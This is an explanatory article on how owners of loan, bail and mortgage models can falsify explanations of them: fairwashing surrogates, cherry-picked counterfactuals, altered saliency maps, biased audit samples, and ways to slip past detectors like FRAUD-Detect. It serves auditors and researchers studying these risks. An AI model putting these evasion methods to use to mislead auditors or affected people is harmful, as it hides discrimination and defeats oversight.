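# How explanations of AI models can be manipulated: surrogate models, examples and saliency maps

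## What explanations of AI models are, and who could falsify them

An explanation of an AI model is an understandable account of why the model gave a certain output or how it behaves in general. People ask for explanations because models now help decide who gets loans and bail, and because many of these models are black boxes, meaning that the person judging one cannot see or cannot understand its inner workings. The party that runs the model usually also supplies the explanation, and it may have something to hide. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly shown that this party can produce explanations that make a discriminatory or broken model look fine.

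A developer can explain a model in two ways. The first is to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, so that the model is its own explanation. The second is to build whichever model predicts best and run a separate method on it after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, write that the second approach is attractive because the model can be as complicated as its owner likes and the owner need not disclose it. But the explanation is then separate from the model, and the two can disagree. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on explanations, observe that an attacker can exploit this so that the explanation doesn't match what the model does.

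Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans, and the model approves men who earn at least 30,000 a year and women who earn at least 50,000. Nobody outside the company knows this. A real model would more likely infer sex from other facts correlated with it, but this simpler rule keeps the arithmetic short.

An American lender must disclose the principal reasons for denying a credit application, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in its official commentary on the federal credit rules. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) added that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it can't give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the withdrawal did not change. So our lender must explain its denials, and a truthful explanation would reveal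 its own wrongdoing.

### Three families of explanation

The lender could train a second, much simpler model to imitate the first one's outputs, and publish the simple one. This is a surrogate model. It might read:

> If the applicant earns 40,000 or more, approve.  
> Otherwise, refuse.

A surrogate can approximate the whole model or only its behaviour on cases similar to a single applicant's. Researchers call the second kind local.

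Or the lender could explain by example. One way is to publish a sample of past cases and let people judge for themselves:

> Two men earning 62,000 and 28,000 applied for a loan. The one earning 62,000 got it.  
> Two women earning 58,000 and 26,000 applied for a loan. The one earning 58,000 got it.

Another way is the counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have had to differ in her case for the decision to change:

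> You earn 45,000, and we refused your application.  
> At 50,000 we would have approved it.

The last family is for models that take in images. Say the lender also writes mortgages, and a model scores photographs of the houses that borrowers offer as security. A saliency map is a copy of the photograph that marks how much each part influenced the score:

> Roof and front wall: bright red.  
> Cars parked in the street: dark.

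A reader of that map concludes that the model judges the building and ignores the neighbours' cars. The simplest way to make such a map is to compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, written ∇ₓf(x). For every pixel, the gradient measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) gives this gradient as its first example of an explanation.

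The division into three kinds of explanation comes from the related-work survey in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021). The paper's introduction lists counterfactual explanations separately from example-based and visualization-based ones, but the survey counts them as example-based, which leaves three kinds. The grouping is useful for sorting experiments but probably shouldn't be relied on for more than that, since some popular methods fit it badly.

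### Fidelity and the gap between groups

How good is a surrogate? The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the model it imitates. Write b for the black-box model, e for the surrogate and X for the set of cases. Then

fidelity(e) = (1/|X|) · Σ 1[e(x) = b(x)],

where the sum runs over all cases x in X, and the term 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

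For fairness there are many competing measures. The simplest is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share who receive the positive decision:

gap = |P(ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(ŷ = 1 | group B)|,

where ŷ = 1 means "approved". Here are ten invented applicants, with the decisions of the lender's model and of two candidate surrogates. Each surrogate is a single cut-off on income.

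| Applicant | Sex | Income | Lender's model | Cut-off at 46,000 | Cut-off at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 62,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | man | 55,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | man | 48,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| 4 | man | 35,000 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | man | 28,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | woman | 58,000 | approve | approve | approve |
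| 7 | woman | 45,000 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 8 | woman | 38,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 9 | woman | 33,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 10 | woman | 26,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The lender's model approves four men in five and one woman in five, so its gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The surrogate with an income cut-off of 46,000 disagrees with the model only about applicant 4. Its fidelity is 9/10, the highest possible here with a single income cut-off, and its gap is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the cut-off is lowered to 40,000, the surrogate also disagrees with the model about applicant 7. Fidelity drops to 8/10, and the gap drops to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At 30,000, fidelity is 7/10 and the gap is zero.

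The lender can therefore make its explanation look fairer by accepting lower fidelity. High fidelity doesn't determine the gap, either. The surrogate "approve every man, refuse every woman" differs from the model only on applicants 5 and 6, so it has the same fidelity as the cut-off at 40,000, 8/10, but its gap is 1.

One weakness of the gap is that it doesn't show where a difference comes from. The cut-off at 46,000 doesn't use sex but still leaves a gap of 0.4, because the men in the table earn more. According to the CFPB's page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, a US federal credit regulation, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which unequal outcomes could count against a lender without proof of intent. A gap alone therefore no longer breaches the regulation, but our lender still has to conceal its higher bar for women, which does.

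### Fairwashing, and who does it to whom

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this kind of concealment its name. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair when they might not be. Their test for a surrogate has two parts: its fidelity is high, and its unfairness is well below that of the model it claims to describe. A lender that publishes the cut-off at 40,000 because of its small gap is fairwashing, if a bit clumsily. (They also wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for such surrogates automatically.)

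Security researchers use a threat model to specify who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change and what the checker can see. The attacker here is the model owner.

Bordt and colleagues separate cooperative settings from adversarial ones, where a model's owner may have a reason to cheat. When a company builds a skin cancer tool together with the doctors who will use it, everybody wants the explanation to be right. A bank that turns down a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) consider a company that fears an audit and gives the auditor a surrogate that makes its model look better than it is. In both cases, secrecy makes cheating easier. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, note that organisations keep models confidential for ordinary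 legal and commercial reasons, and that this confidentiality lets an owner decide with one model and explain with another, or change the model after the audit.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't fulfil their legal purpose in adversarial settings. For any one decision, a post-hoc method can usually produce several defensible explanations, so the model's owner can choose whichever suits them, and outsiders can't tell whether the choice was honest. This argument holds even if many lenders have nothing to hide and would rather not risk a fine for lying.

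Two kinds of people could check an explanation, the person affected by the decision and an auditor. The affected person typically sees one decision and one explanation. She could in principle look for contradictions between her explanation and other people's, but as Yadav and colleagues point out, that takes many pairs of decisions and explanations, which no individual customer has. An auditor (a regulator, a hired examiner, a court expert, a journalist) may also get a surrogate, a data set, and perhaps permission to run test cases through the model. Auditors' access varies enormously, and it determines which tricks will work.

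### Four things an owner can alter

Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker changes: the data, the model or the explanation. Their "data" covers both a single input and a whole collection of records. It is useful to separate the two, which gives four kinds of attack.

The owner can retrain the model so that its explanations change while its decisions hardly do. An easier method is to leave that model in charge of decisions and generate the explanations from a second, well-behaved model. Noppel and Wressnegger call this sort of control "system manipulation", the strongest threat in their scheme. They note that it makes perfect fidelity easy, because the original model still makes the decisions and so they don't change at all.

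The data shown to the auditor can also be manipulated. The sample of two men and two women above consists of applicants 1, 5, 6 and 10 from the table. Every record is genuine, and the gap within the sample is zero. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies the general problem. It covers ways to doctor an audit data set until it seems to satisfy a fairness metric, along with statistical tests that might catch the doctoring.

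With images, the owner can alter the input. Baniecki and Biecek show a photograph of a dog with changes too small for the eye to see. The model still outputs "dog", but the map of what it relied on looks completely different. Our mortgage lender could alter a photograph of a house in the same way before showing an auditor the map.

The last of the four is the choice of explanation, which may be the most awkward because it needs no falsehood. Applicant 7 is a woman who earns 45,000. The lender could truthfully tell her either "At 50,000 we would have approved you" or "As a man you would have been approved", and it sends her the first. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats this freedom to choose among several valid counterfactuals as an opportunity for manipulation. Methods that don't produce several answers often have settings, such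 as how many nearby cases to sample and how far away to look. Yadav and colleagues warn that an owner can tune these until a discriminatory decision seems benign.

### Honest mistakes and outside attackers

An honest lender trying only for the highest fidelity would publish the rule with the cut-off at 46,000, even though that rule shows a gap of 0.4 and the model's gap is 0.6. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* notes, about one proposed check for fairwashing, that some divergence is inevitable whenever a surrogate is imperfect. An explanation that makes a model look better than it is therefore gives reason to suspect manipulation, but is far from proof of it.

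Applicants can also be given wrong reasons when nobody intends to mislead them. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay 2.5 million dollars in a settlement with Massachusetts, which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) summarises. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who declined an applicant by hand had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times lacked some of the actual reasons. Earnest's models had weighed the default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college, for example, but some versions of the menu did not include all the educational variables, so employees picked other reasons. When an automated system failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the applicant, without any insight into the model.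 Earnest denies the allegations. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that the company "knew or should have known" that these practices were unfair or deceptive, which is a much weaker claim than that it planned to mislead applicants.

Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, distinguish dark patterns, which are deliberate tricks on the user, from explainability pitfalls, which are harmful effects that nobody intended. They illustrate pitfalls with a study in which people watched three robots cross a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its internal estimates of how good each possible action was. Nobody could learn from these numbers why an action was better. People with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand and still rated it more intelligent,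 and people without one took its incomprehensibility as a sign of intelligence. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a similar effect, an illusion of understanding, in which users wrongly believe they understand a model. Ehsan and Riedl add that anyone who knows where a pitfall lies can use it on purpose.

A second question is whether anyone intended the model to be biased. Our lender may never have set out to treat women worse. Perhaps the model learned to do so from old decisions, and the company found out later and decided to keep quiet. Noppel and Wressnegger call it "secondary" whether anyone introduced the bias on purpose. That seems right here, because fairwashing starts when the owner knowingly misdescribes what the model does.

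Outsiders can also attack explanations, at the owner's expense. A borrower might retouch the photograph of a house so that the model overvalues it while the saliency map still looks normal. This attacker wants to change the decision without making the explanation look suspicious, whereas a fairwashing owner wants to keep the decisions and change the explanation. Only five of the 31 entries in Noppel and Wressnegger's table of attacks are classed as fairwashing. The other 26 are still relevant because an owner could use many of the same techniques. Tampering with the model's weights is easier for the lender than for an outsider, because the lender already has access to them.

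## A fair-looking rule list for an unfair model

The lender in the previous section found its fair-looking surrogate by moving a single income cut-off. A real model uses a dozen or more facts about each person, which makes it much harder to find a short set of rules that imitates the model closely and also shows a small gap between groups. LaundryML, the program that Aïvodji and colleagues wrote in 2019, automates the search. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a company's decisions and demand to know how it made them. The company has to answer with one explanation that covers the whole group.

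LaundryML's explanations are rule lists. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that one reads from the top, and the first rule that fits a case settles it. If no rule fits, a default answer applies. The lender's might read:

> If income is 60,000 or more, approve.  
> Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse.  
> Otherwise, if income is 40,000 or more, approve.  
> Otherwise, refuse.

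This list has three rules and a default.

### How the search works

LaundryML first runs the complainants' records through the black-box model and labels each one with the model's prediction, ignoring whether the person actually repaid a loan. This step only requires the ability to query the model, so the method works on any type of model.

The program then looks for the rule list with the lowest score, where

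score = (1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K.

The error is the share of complainants for whom the list and the black box give different answers, which is 1 minus the fidelity. Unfairness is the demographic parity gap in the list's own answers, and K is the number of rules. The constant λ is a penalty per rule that keeps the list short enough to read. At λ = 0.005, an extra rule improves the score only if it lowers the rest of the score by more than 0.005. The company sets β, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much it wants the list to look fair. At β = 0, the search ignores unfairness and finds the most faithful short list.

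Two invented lists, A and B, are equally long, so the λ term is the same for both and can be left out. List A has an error of 0.05 and an unfairness of 0.13. List B has an error of 0.09 and an unfairness of 0.06. A then scores 0.05 + 0.08β and B scores 0.09 − 0.03β. The scores are equal when 0.11β = 0.04, or β ≈ 0.36.

| β | Score of A | Score of B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.090 | A |
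| 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.084 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.075 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.063 | B |

Once β passes 0.36, the company gives up four points of fidelity and more than halves the gap it has to show.

LaundryML finds the lowest-scoring rule list with CORELS, an existing program that searches for the best rule list. CORELS arranges all candidate lists as a branching tree and drops a branch once it can prove that nothing on it beats the best list found so far. The original version scores lists only on error and length, and Aïvodji and colleagues added the unfairness term.

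The company may have wishes that the formula leaves out, so the program generates more lists for it to choose from. It forbids the conditions in the best list one at a time, searches again after each change, and puts the resulting lists in a queue ordered by score. Then it takes the next list from the queue and repeats the procedure. In the experiments it stops after 50 lists, and the company picks the most convenient one.

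### Results on census and court records

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two data sets. Adult Income holds 1994 US census records for 32,561 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. ProPublica Recidivism holds records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They compared men with women in the first data set and racial groups in the second. In both cases the black box was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

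They split each data set into three parts: one to train the black box, one to represent the complainants, and one for testing. They ran twelve searches per data set, one for each combination of two λ values and six β values, and got 50 lists from each search. They kept the lists with at most half the black box's gap and chose the one with the highest fidelity. They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks how strongly each feature affects a model's outputs.

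| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the black box among complainants | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| Rank of sex or race in the black box | 2nd | 5th |
| Rank of sex or race in the rule list | last | 13th |

The Adult Income result is convincing. The list agrees with the black box for about ten people in eleven, and an auditor who ran FairML on it would conclude that sex hardly matters. The other result is much weaker, since a list with a fidelity of 0.748 contradicts the model for about one person in four. The definition of fairwashing that Aïvodji and colleagues use requires high fidelity but sets no threshold. A fidelity of 0.748 barely counts as high, and an auditor who required 0.9 would have rejected the list.

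The program can also build a separate list for a single complainant from her neighbourhood, the 10% of complainants whose records most resemble hers. Fidelity then means only that the list gives her the same answer as the black box. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for the 2,634 rejected women in Adult Income and the 285 rejected black defendants in ProPublica Recidivism whose neighbourhoods showed a gap above 0.05.

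For 92.9% of the women, the search at β = 0.1 found at least one list that agreed with the black box, and at β = 0.9 it found one for all of them. It found one for every defendant at every β. At β = 0.9, each woman could have received a list with no gap, and each defendant could have received one with at most half the black box's gap.

This is easy to achieve, though, because a list that refuses everybody in the neighbourhood has a gap of zero and agrees that the woman should be refused. That may be why agreement rose with β, when one would expect it to fall. The lists also don't have to be consistent with each other, so two similar women could get incompatible reasons.

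### How much a few disagreements can hide

A simple derivation shows how misleading a surrogate can be about fairness when it agrees with the model 96% of the time.

Let d be the share of all cases on which the surrogate and the model disagree, so d = 1 − fidelity. Let d_A and d_B be the same share within each of two groups, and let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population. Then

d = p_A · d_A + p_B · d_B.

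Group A's approval rate can't differ between model and surrogate by more than d_A, because every change in the rate requires changed answers. The same goes for group B. The gap moves furthest when one group's rate goes up and the other's goes down, so it moves by at most d_A + d_B. For a fixed d, that sum is largest when all the disagreements fall in the smaller group, where each one counts for more. With s for the smaller group's share of the population,

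|gap of surrogate − gap of model| ≤ (1 − fidelity) / s.

If the smaller group is a third of the population, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on 4% of cases can change the gap in approval rates by 0.04 / (1/3) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Suppose 600 men and 300 women apply for loans, and the model approves 300 of the men (50%) and 114 of the women (38%). A surrogate that approves 36 more women but otherwise gives the same answers has an approval rate of 50% for both groups. It still agrees with the model on 864 of 900 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%.

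The example with ten applicants in the previous section reaches this limit. The two groups are equal in size, so each disagreement can change the gap by up to 0.2, and each one changed it by that full amount at all three cut-offs.

The limit is harder to reach in practice because a short rule list can't single out 36 particular women. It needs a readable condition that happens to cover them and few other people. On Adult Income, LaundryML lowered the gap by 0.072. That requires disagreeing with the model on at most 3.6% of people, the figure for two groups of equal size, but the chosen list disagreed on 9.2%. The extra disagreement is probably due to the list having only a few rules.

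An auditor can also use the bound to work out how much fidelity to require. If the smaller group is a third of the population, the surrogate would need a fidelity above 98.3% to guarantee that it misstates the gap by no more than five points. Few simple summaries of a complicated model come close to that level.

Agreement between outputs is still a common way to judge surrogates, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations. The review lists a refinement that computes fidelity separately for each class, which for a lender would mean approvals and refusals. This helps when approvals are rare, but it doesn't compute fidelity separately for men and women.

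Fidelity also depends on which cases it is measured on. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore defines it relative to a stated distribution of inputs, which may differ from the one used to build the surrogate. LaundryML fits its rule lists to the complainants and measures fidelity on those same complainants.

### New people and new models

In the 2019 experiments, doctored surrogates tended to have slightly lower fidelity on the test records, which covered people the surrogates weren't made for. Aïvodji and colleagues thought that a company could get into difficulty if more people joined the complaint. Their 2021 follow-up gives auditors much less reason to expect doctored surrogates to do badly on new people.

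In that study Aïvodji and colleagues used four data sets and four kinds of black box: a random forest, a deep neural network, and AdaBoost and XGBoost, which both add up many small models, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. As surrogates they trained rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions (which turn a weighted sum of facts into a yes or no). They now set a ceiling on unfairness and maximised fidelity below it, whereas the earlier method weighed error against unfairness. They repeated this for 300 ceilings to trace the whole trade-off, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

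They measured unfairness in four ways, one of which was the demographic parity gap. On all four measures, logistic regressions with less than half the black box's unfairness still had high fidelity:

| Data set | People | Groups compared | Parity gap of the black boxes | Fidelity at half the unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | women, men | 0.16–0.17 | above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | 41,175 | aged 30–60, all others | 0.09–0.10 | above 96% |
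| COMPAS (Florida court records) | 6,150 | African-American, Caucasian | 0.24–0.28 | above 81% |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | women, men | 0.02–0.03 | above 90% |

Some of the results in the last column are less alarming than they look. The black boxes for Default Credit had a parity gap of only two or three points, so halving it conceals very little. The gap was largest on COMPAS, but the surrogates there were the least faithful. Adult Income is the worrying case, because the gap was substantial and most people would accept the surrogates' fidelity.

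Aïvodji and colleagues also tested the surrogates on people outside the group of complainants and found about the same trade-offs between fidelity and unfairness. An auditor who checked a surrogate on a second group of people, unknown to the company, would see a considerable drop in fidelity in only a fraction of cases. The researchers point out that a company could shrink even these drops. Building such a surrogate is the same task as training a fair model, with the black box's answers in place of real outcomes, and methods already exist for making a model's fairness carry over to new data. A company could therefore reuse an explanation prepared for one complaint to answer later ones.

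Companies also replace their models, and an old explanation might then stop fitting. To test this, the researchers fitted a surrogate to one black box and measured its fidelity to the other three. On the Adult Income dataset, one surrogate for the deep network had a fidelity of 95% to that network, 94% to AdaBoost, 95% to the random forest and 93% to XGBoost.

That example proves less than it seems to. The ceiling on unfairness was 0.05, measured by predictive equality (the gap between groups in how often the model wrongly gives a positive answer). The deep network's gap was about 0.06, so there was little unfairness to hide. The surrogate's high fidelity to the other models isn't surprising either, because if two models agree on 97% of cases, a surrogate's fidelity to one can't differ from its fidelity to the other by more than three percentage points. For some combinations of models and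 ceilings, the surrogate did not transfer at all.

### The choice among equally faithful surrogates

All of this is possible because many different surrogates imitate a given model about equally well. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. It contains every model of a chosen type whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable.

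Aïvodji and colleagues propose to measure the risk of fairwashing by the range of unfairness within this set. For a given level of fidelity, they look for the surrogate with the smallest gap. If even that surrogate has nearly the same gap as the black box, the owner can't make the model look much fairer than it is. If its gap is close to zero, the owner can make an unfair model look fair. They tried this on deep networks, at fidelities from 70% to 98%, and found a wider range on Adult Income than on COMPAS. This matches their other experiments, in which Adult Income was easier to fairwash. An auditor can use the measure without accusing anybody, since it describes only the opportunity to cheat.

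However, the range is hard to compute. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, note that earlier methods replace the error count with a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise, and tend to underestimate the size of the set and the range of fairness in it. The researchers instead count errors exactly and use a solver that can prove it has found both extremes. Among simple, readable models within 1% of the best training accuracy, they found fairness values ranging from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable for a protected group.

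Their models predict real outcomes, but the same mathematics applies to models that predict a black box's answers. They also cite a bound on how far such models can differ. If the best model is wrong on a share L of cases, another model whose error is at most ε higher can disagree with it on up to 2L + ε of cases. So if the best surrogate has a fidelity of 90%, an equally faithful one could disagree with it on up to one person in five.

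They found that limiting the size of the model narrowed the range of fairness, so an auditor could demand a very short surrogate to give the owner less to choose from. But such limits can also hurt particular subgroups.

To encourage companies to search for fairer models, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, compared random picks from a set of about equally accurate models with a deliberate search for the fairest. The random picks were much less fair. If the same pattern holds for surrogates, an honest owner who looked only for fidelity would seldom land on the fairest-looking one, so a surrogate at the fair end of the range would be grounds for suspicion. The pattern may well not hold, because their set contains every possible way of assigning answers to people, and most of these have no short description, whereas a rule list has to be short.

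### What readers look for in a surrogate

An owner can also deceive people without shrinking the gap, by changing the reasons given for the model's decisions. In *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), law students had to evaluate a model meant to help judges decide on bail.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court topped the list of facts to use. The researchers then built a "black box" model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and failures to appear. The black box was itself a readable set of rules, so they could show it to some participants and find out whether people who understood it would trust it.

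They also produced three surrogates with a program that let them specify which facts to include or avoid. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
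| First surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The 41 students were spread over four versions, so each percentage comes from about ten people, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between about 10% and the other two is too large to dismiss as chance. The students' written reasons support this, because they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. All the students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

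The fidelities are unusually high, probably because the surrogates were approximating a set of rules of the same kind. But even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a small example. In it, two facts about each person, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs yes when x₂ ≥ 0 and the surrogate outputs yes when x₁ ≥ 0, so their outputs always match. If the model shouldn't use x₂ but x₁ is acceptable, the surrogate hides the misuse. In real data, such facts match less exactly, as with race and postcode, but often closely enough to hide it.

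A surrogate with perfect fidelity has the same disparity in approval rates as the model. An auditor will therefore find the whole disparity by calculating approval rates from the surrogate, but will miss it by only searching the rules for the word "race". LaundryML instead shrinks the disparity in the surrogate's approval rates, which reduces its fidelity, but its score does nothing to keep race or sex out of the rules.

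Researchers sometimes study an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one that they can't inspect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly finds that two language models can agree in their predictions but differ in their attributions, meaning how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It recommends checking a stand-in at the level researchers want to draw conclusions about.

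Owners may also be able to hide a model's discrimination deep in the surrogate. People read a decision tree from the top and expect the most important questions there. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, found that even when a model refuses every member of a group, its owner can push the question about group membership as far down the surrogate tree as they like. The researchers had assumed it would be one of the first questions. A reader who stops after the first few levels, or who receives a tree trimmed for legibility, would miss it.

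Lakkaraju and Bastani tried one remedy. They let six other students query the model through an interactive program, which could, for example, produce separate rules for defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. Six people is a very small sample, and the remedy depends on the model's owner offering a tool that gives accurate answers.

### Checking fidelity group by group

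Overall fidelity can hide where the disagreements are. At the end of their 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues suggested that a doctored surrogate might have low fidelity for particular subgroups, and that one could perhaps train a program to notice. A year later Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned this into a detector called FRAUD-Detect. (Aïvodji is one of the eight authors.)

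The idea follows from a short calculation. Let r be the share of a group that the model approves. Let T be the share of those approved people whom the surrogate also approves, and F the share of the refused people whom the surrogate approves by mistake. The surrogate's approval rate for the group is then

r · T + (1 − r) · F.

If T and F are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

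gap of surrogate = (T − F) · gap of model.

With T = 0.95 and F = 0.05, a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.18. So a surrogate that is equally imperfect for both groups makes the model look a little fairer, even if nobody intends it. Shamsabadi and colleagues call this part of the effect irreducible. To make the gap much smaller while keeping fidelity high, an owner has to let T or F differ between the groups. If T and F are each the same for both groups, the gap disappears only when T = F, which makes the surrogate's answers unrelated to the model's.

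The lender's cut-off at 40,000 shows this pattern. The model approved four of the five men and one of the five women. The surrogate approves only three men, all of whom the model approved, and two women, one of whom the model refused.

FRAUD-Detect needs the complainants' records, the decisions they received and the ability to query the surrogate, but not access to the model. For each group it computes T, F, 1 − T and 1 − F. It then compares the two groups' figures using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

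Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on Adult Income, Bank Marketing and COMPAS with the same four kinds of black box as the 2021 study. In general, the divergence grew as they reduced the surrogate's gap. For decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence.

The threshold is difficult to set. On Bank Marketing the signal was very faint. For trees that explained AdaBoost, the average divergence was 0.035 at 5% fairwashing and 0.034 at 50%, so no threshold could separate the two. On COMPAS the averages at the 5% level were between 0.10 and 0.17. A threshold that suits one data set would therefore be useless on another, and an auditor who sees only one surrogate from one company has no obvious way to calibrate it.

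Honest surrogates can also raise suspicion, because their fidelity can differ between groups. The lender's most faithful cut-off, 46,000, disagrees with the model about one man and no women. *SoK: Taming the Triangle*, a 2023 survey by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, cites experiments in finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice in which the fidelity of ordinary explanations also varied significantly between subgroups.

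An owner who knows about the detector can also choose a surrogate to evade it. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated this by searching for the smallest gap among surrogates whose error and divergence stayed under set limits. On COMPAS, an AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the owner could present a surrogate with no gap and escape detection, but with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the owner could show was 0.107.

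They take this as evidence that the detector is robust, because the owner has to give up so much to evade it. But 0.107 is half of 0.214, and half was the standard for LaundryML's lists to count as successful in 2019. The stricter threshold of 0.1 would also catch many surrogates that conceal almost nothing, since the average divergence at the 5% level was 0.101 for the same kind of surrogate and black box. The detector is useful because it makes cheating harder, but on these numbers it can't settle whether a particular company cheated.

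Nobody seems to have published an independent test of FRAUD-Detect in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is a remark in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that large differences in fidelity between subgroups "can suggest fairwashing", and the evidence from FRAUD-Detect is no stronger than that. The method also depends on the complainants' decisions being genuine. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model of an audit, that an auditor without any outside reference can't detect fairwashing. Letters that people received from the company could serve as such a reference.

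The bail surrogates point to a kind of manipulation that FRAUD-Detect would miss. If a surrogate replaces race with a perfectly correlated fact, it agrees with the model about everyone, so T is 1 and F is 0 in both groups and the divergence is zero. The auditor would have to compare the groups' approval rates directly, and then check whether the model actually uses the innocent-looking fact.

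## A published sample chosen to look fair and representative

A lender could publish some of its actual decisions instead of a surrogate, and anyone could then compute each group's approval rate. These records may not be an explanation in the strict sense, but they let outsiders judge the model by its results. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that a model's owner can still make an unfair model look fair by choosing which records to publish, even if every record and decision is genuine.

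A company has reasons to publish only a sample, since nobody can check a fairness score published on its own and publishing everything would give away confidential information.

### Crude and stealthy selection

The paper's main example is a loan model that uses the same rule as our lender. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 and half the applicants are women. The model approves men who earn at least 30,000 and women who earn at least 50,000, so it approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 0.2. The lender has 1,000 records and publishes 200 of them.

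| | Honest sample | Published sample |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved / refused | 70 / 30 | 60 / 40 |
| Women approved / refused | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0 |

The crude way to get the right-hand column is to sort the records into four bins (approved men, refused men, approved women, refused women) and draw the required number from each at random. Fukuchi and colleagues call this case-control sampling, a term from medical statistics. The opening section's sample of four applicants was a small example. All four earned either at most 28,000 or at least 58,000, although six of the ten applicants in the table earned amounts in between. An auditor who knows roughly how applicants' incomes, ages or postcodes are distributed might notice such a mismatch.

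Stealthily biased sampling uses the same numbers of approvals and refusals, but it picks the individual records so that the sample resembles an honest one as closely as possible. The measure of resemblance is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving people from place to place. In symbols,

W(μ, ν) = min Σ π(i, j) · d(i, j),

where ν is the honest distribution, μ is the doctored one, π(i, j) is the share of people moved between records i and j, and d(i, j) is how much those two records differ. The minimum runs over all ways of moving people that turn one distribution into the other.

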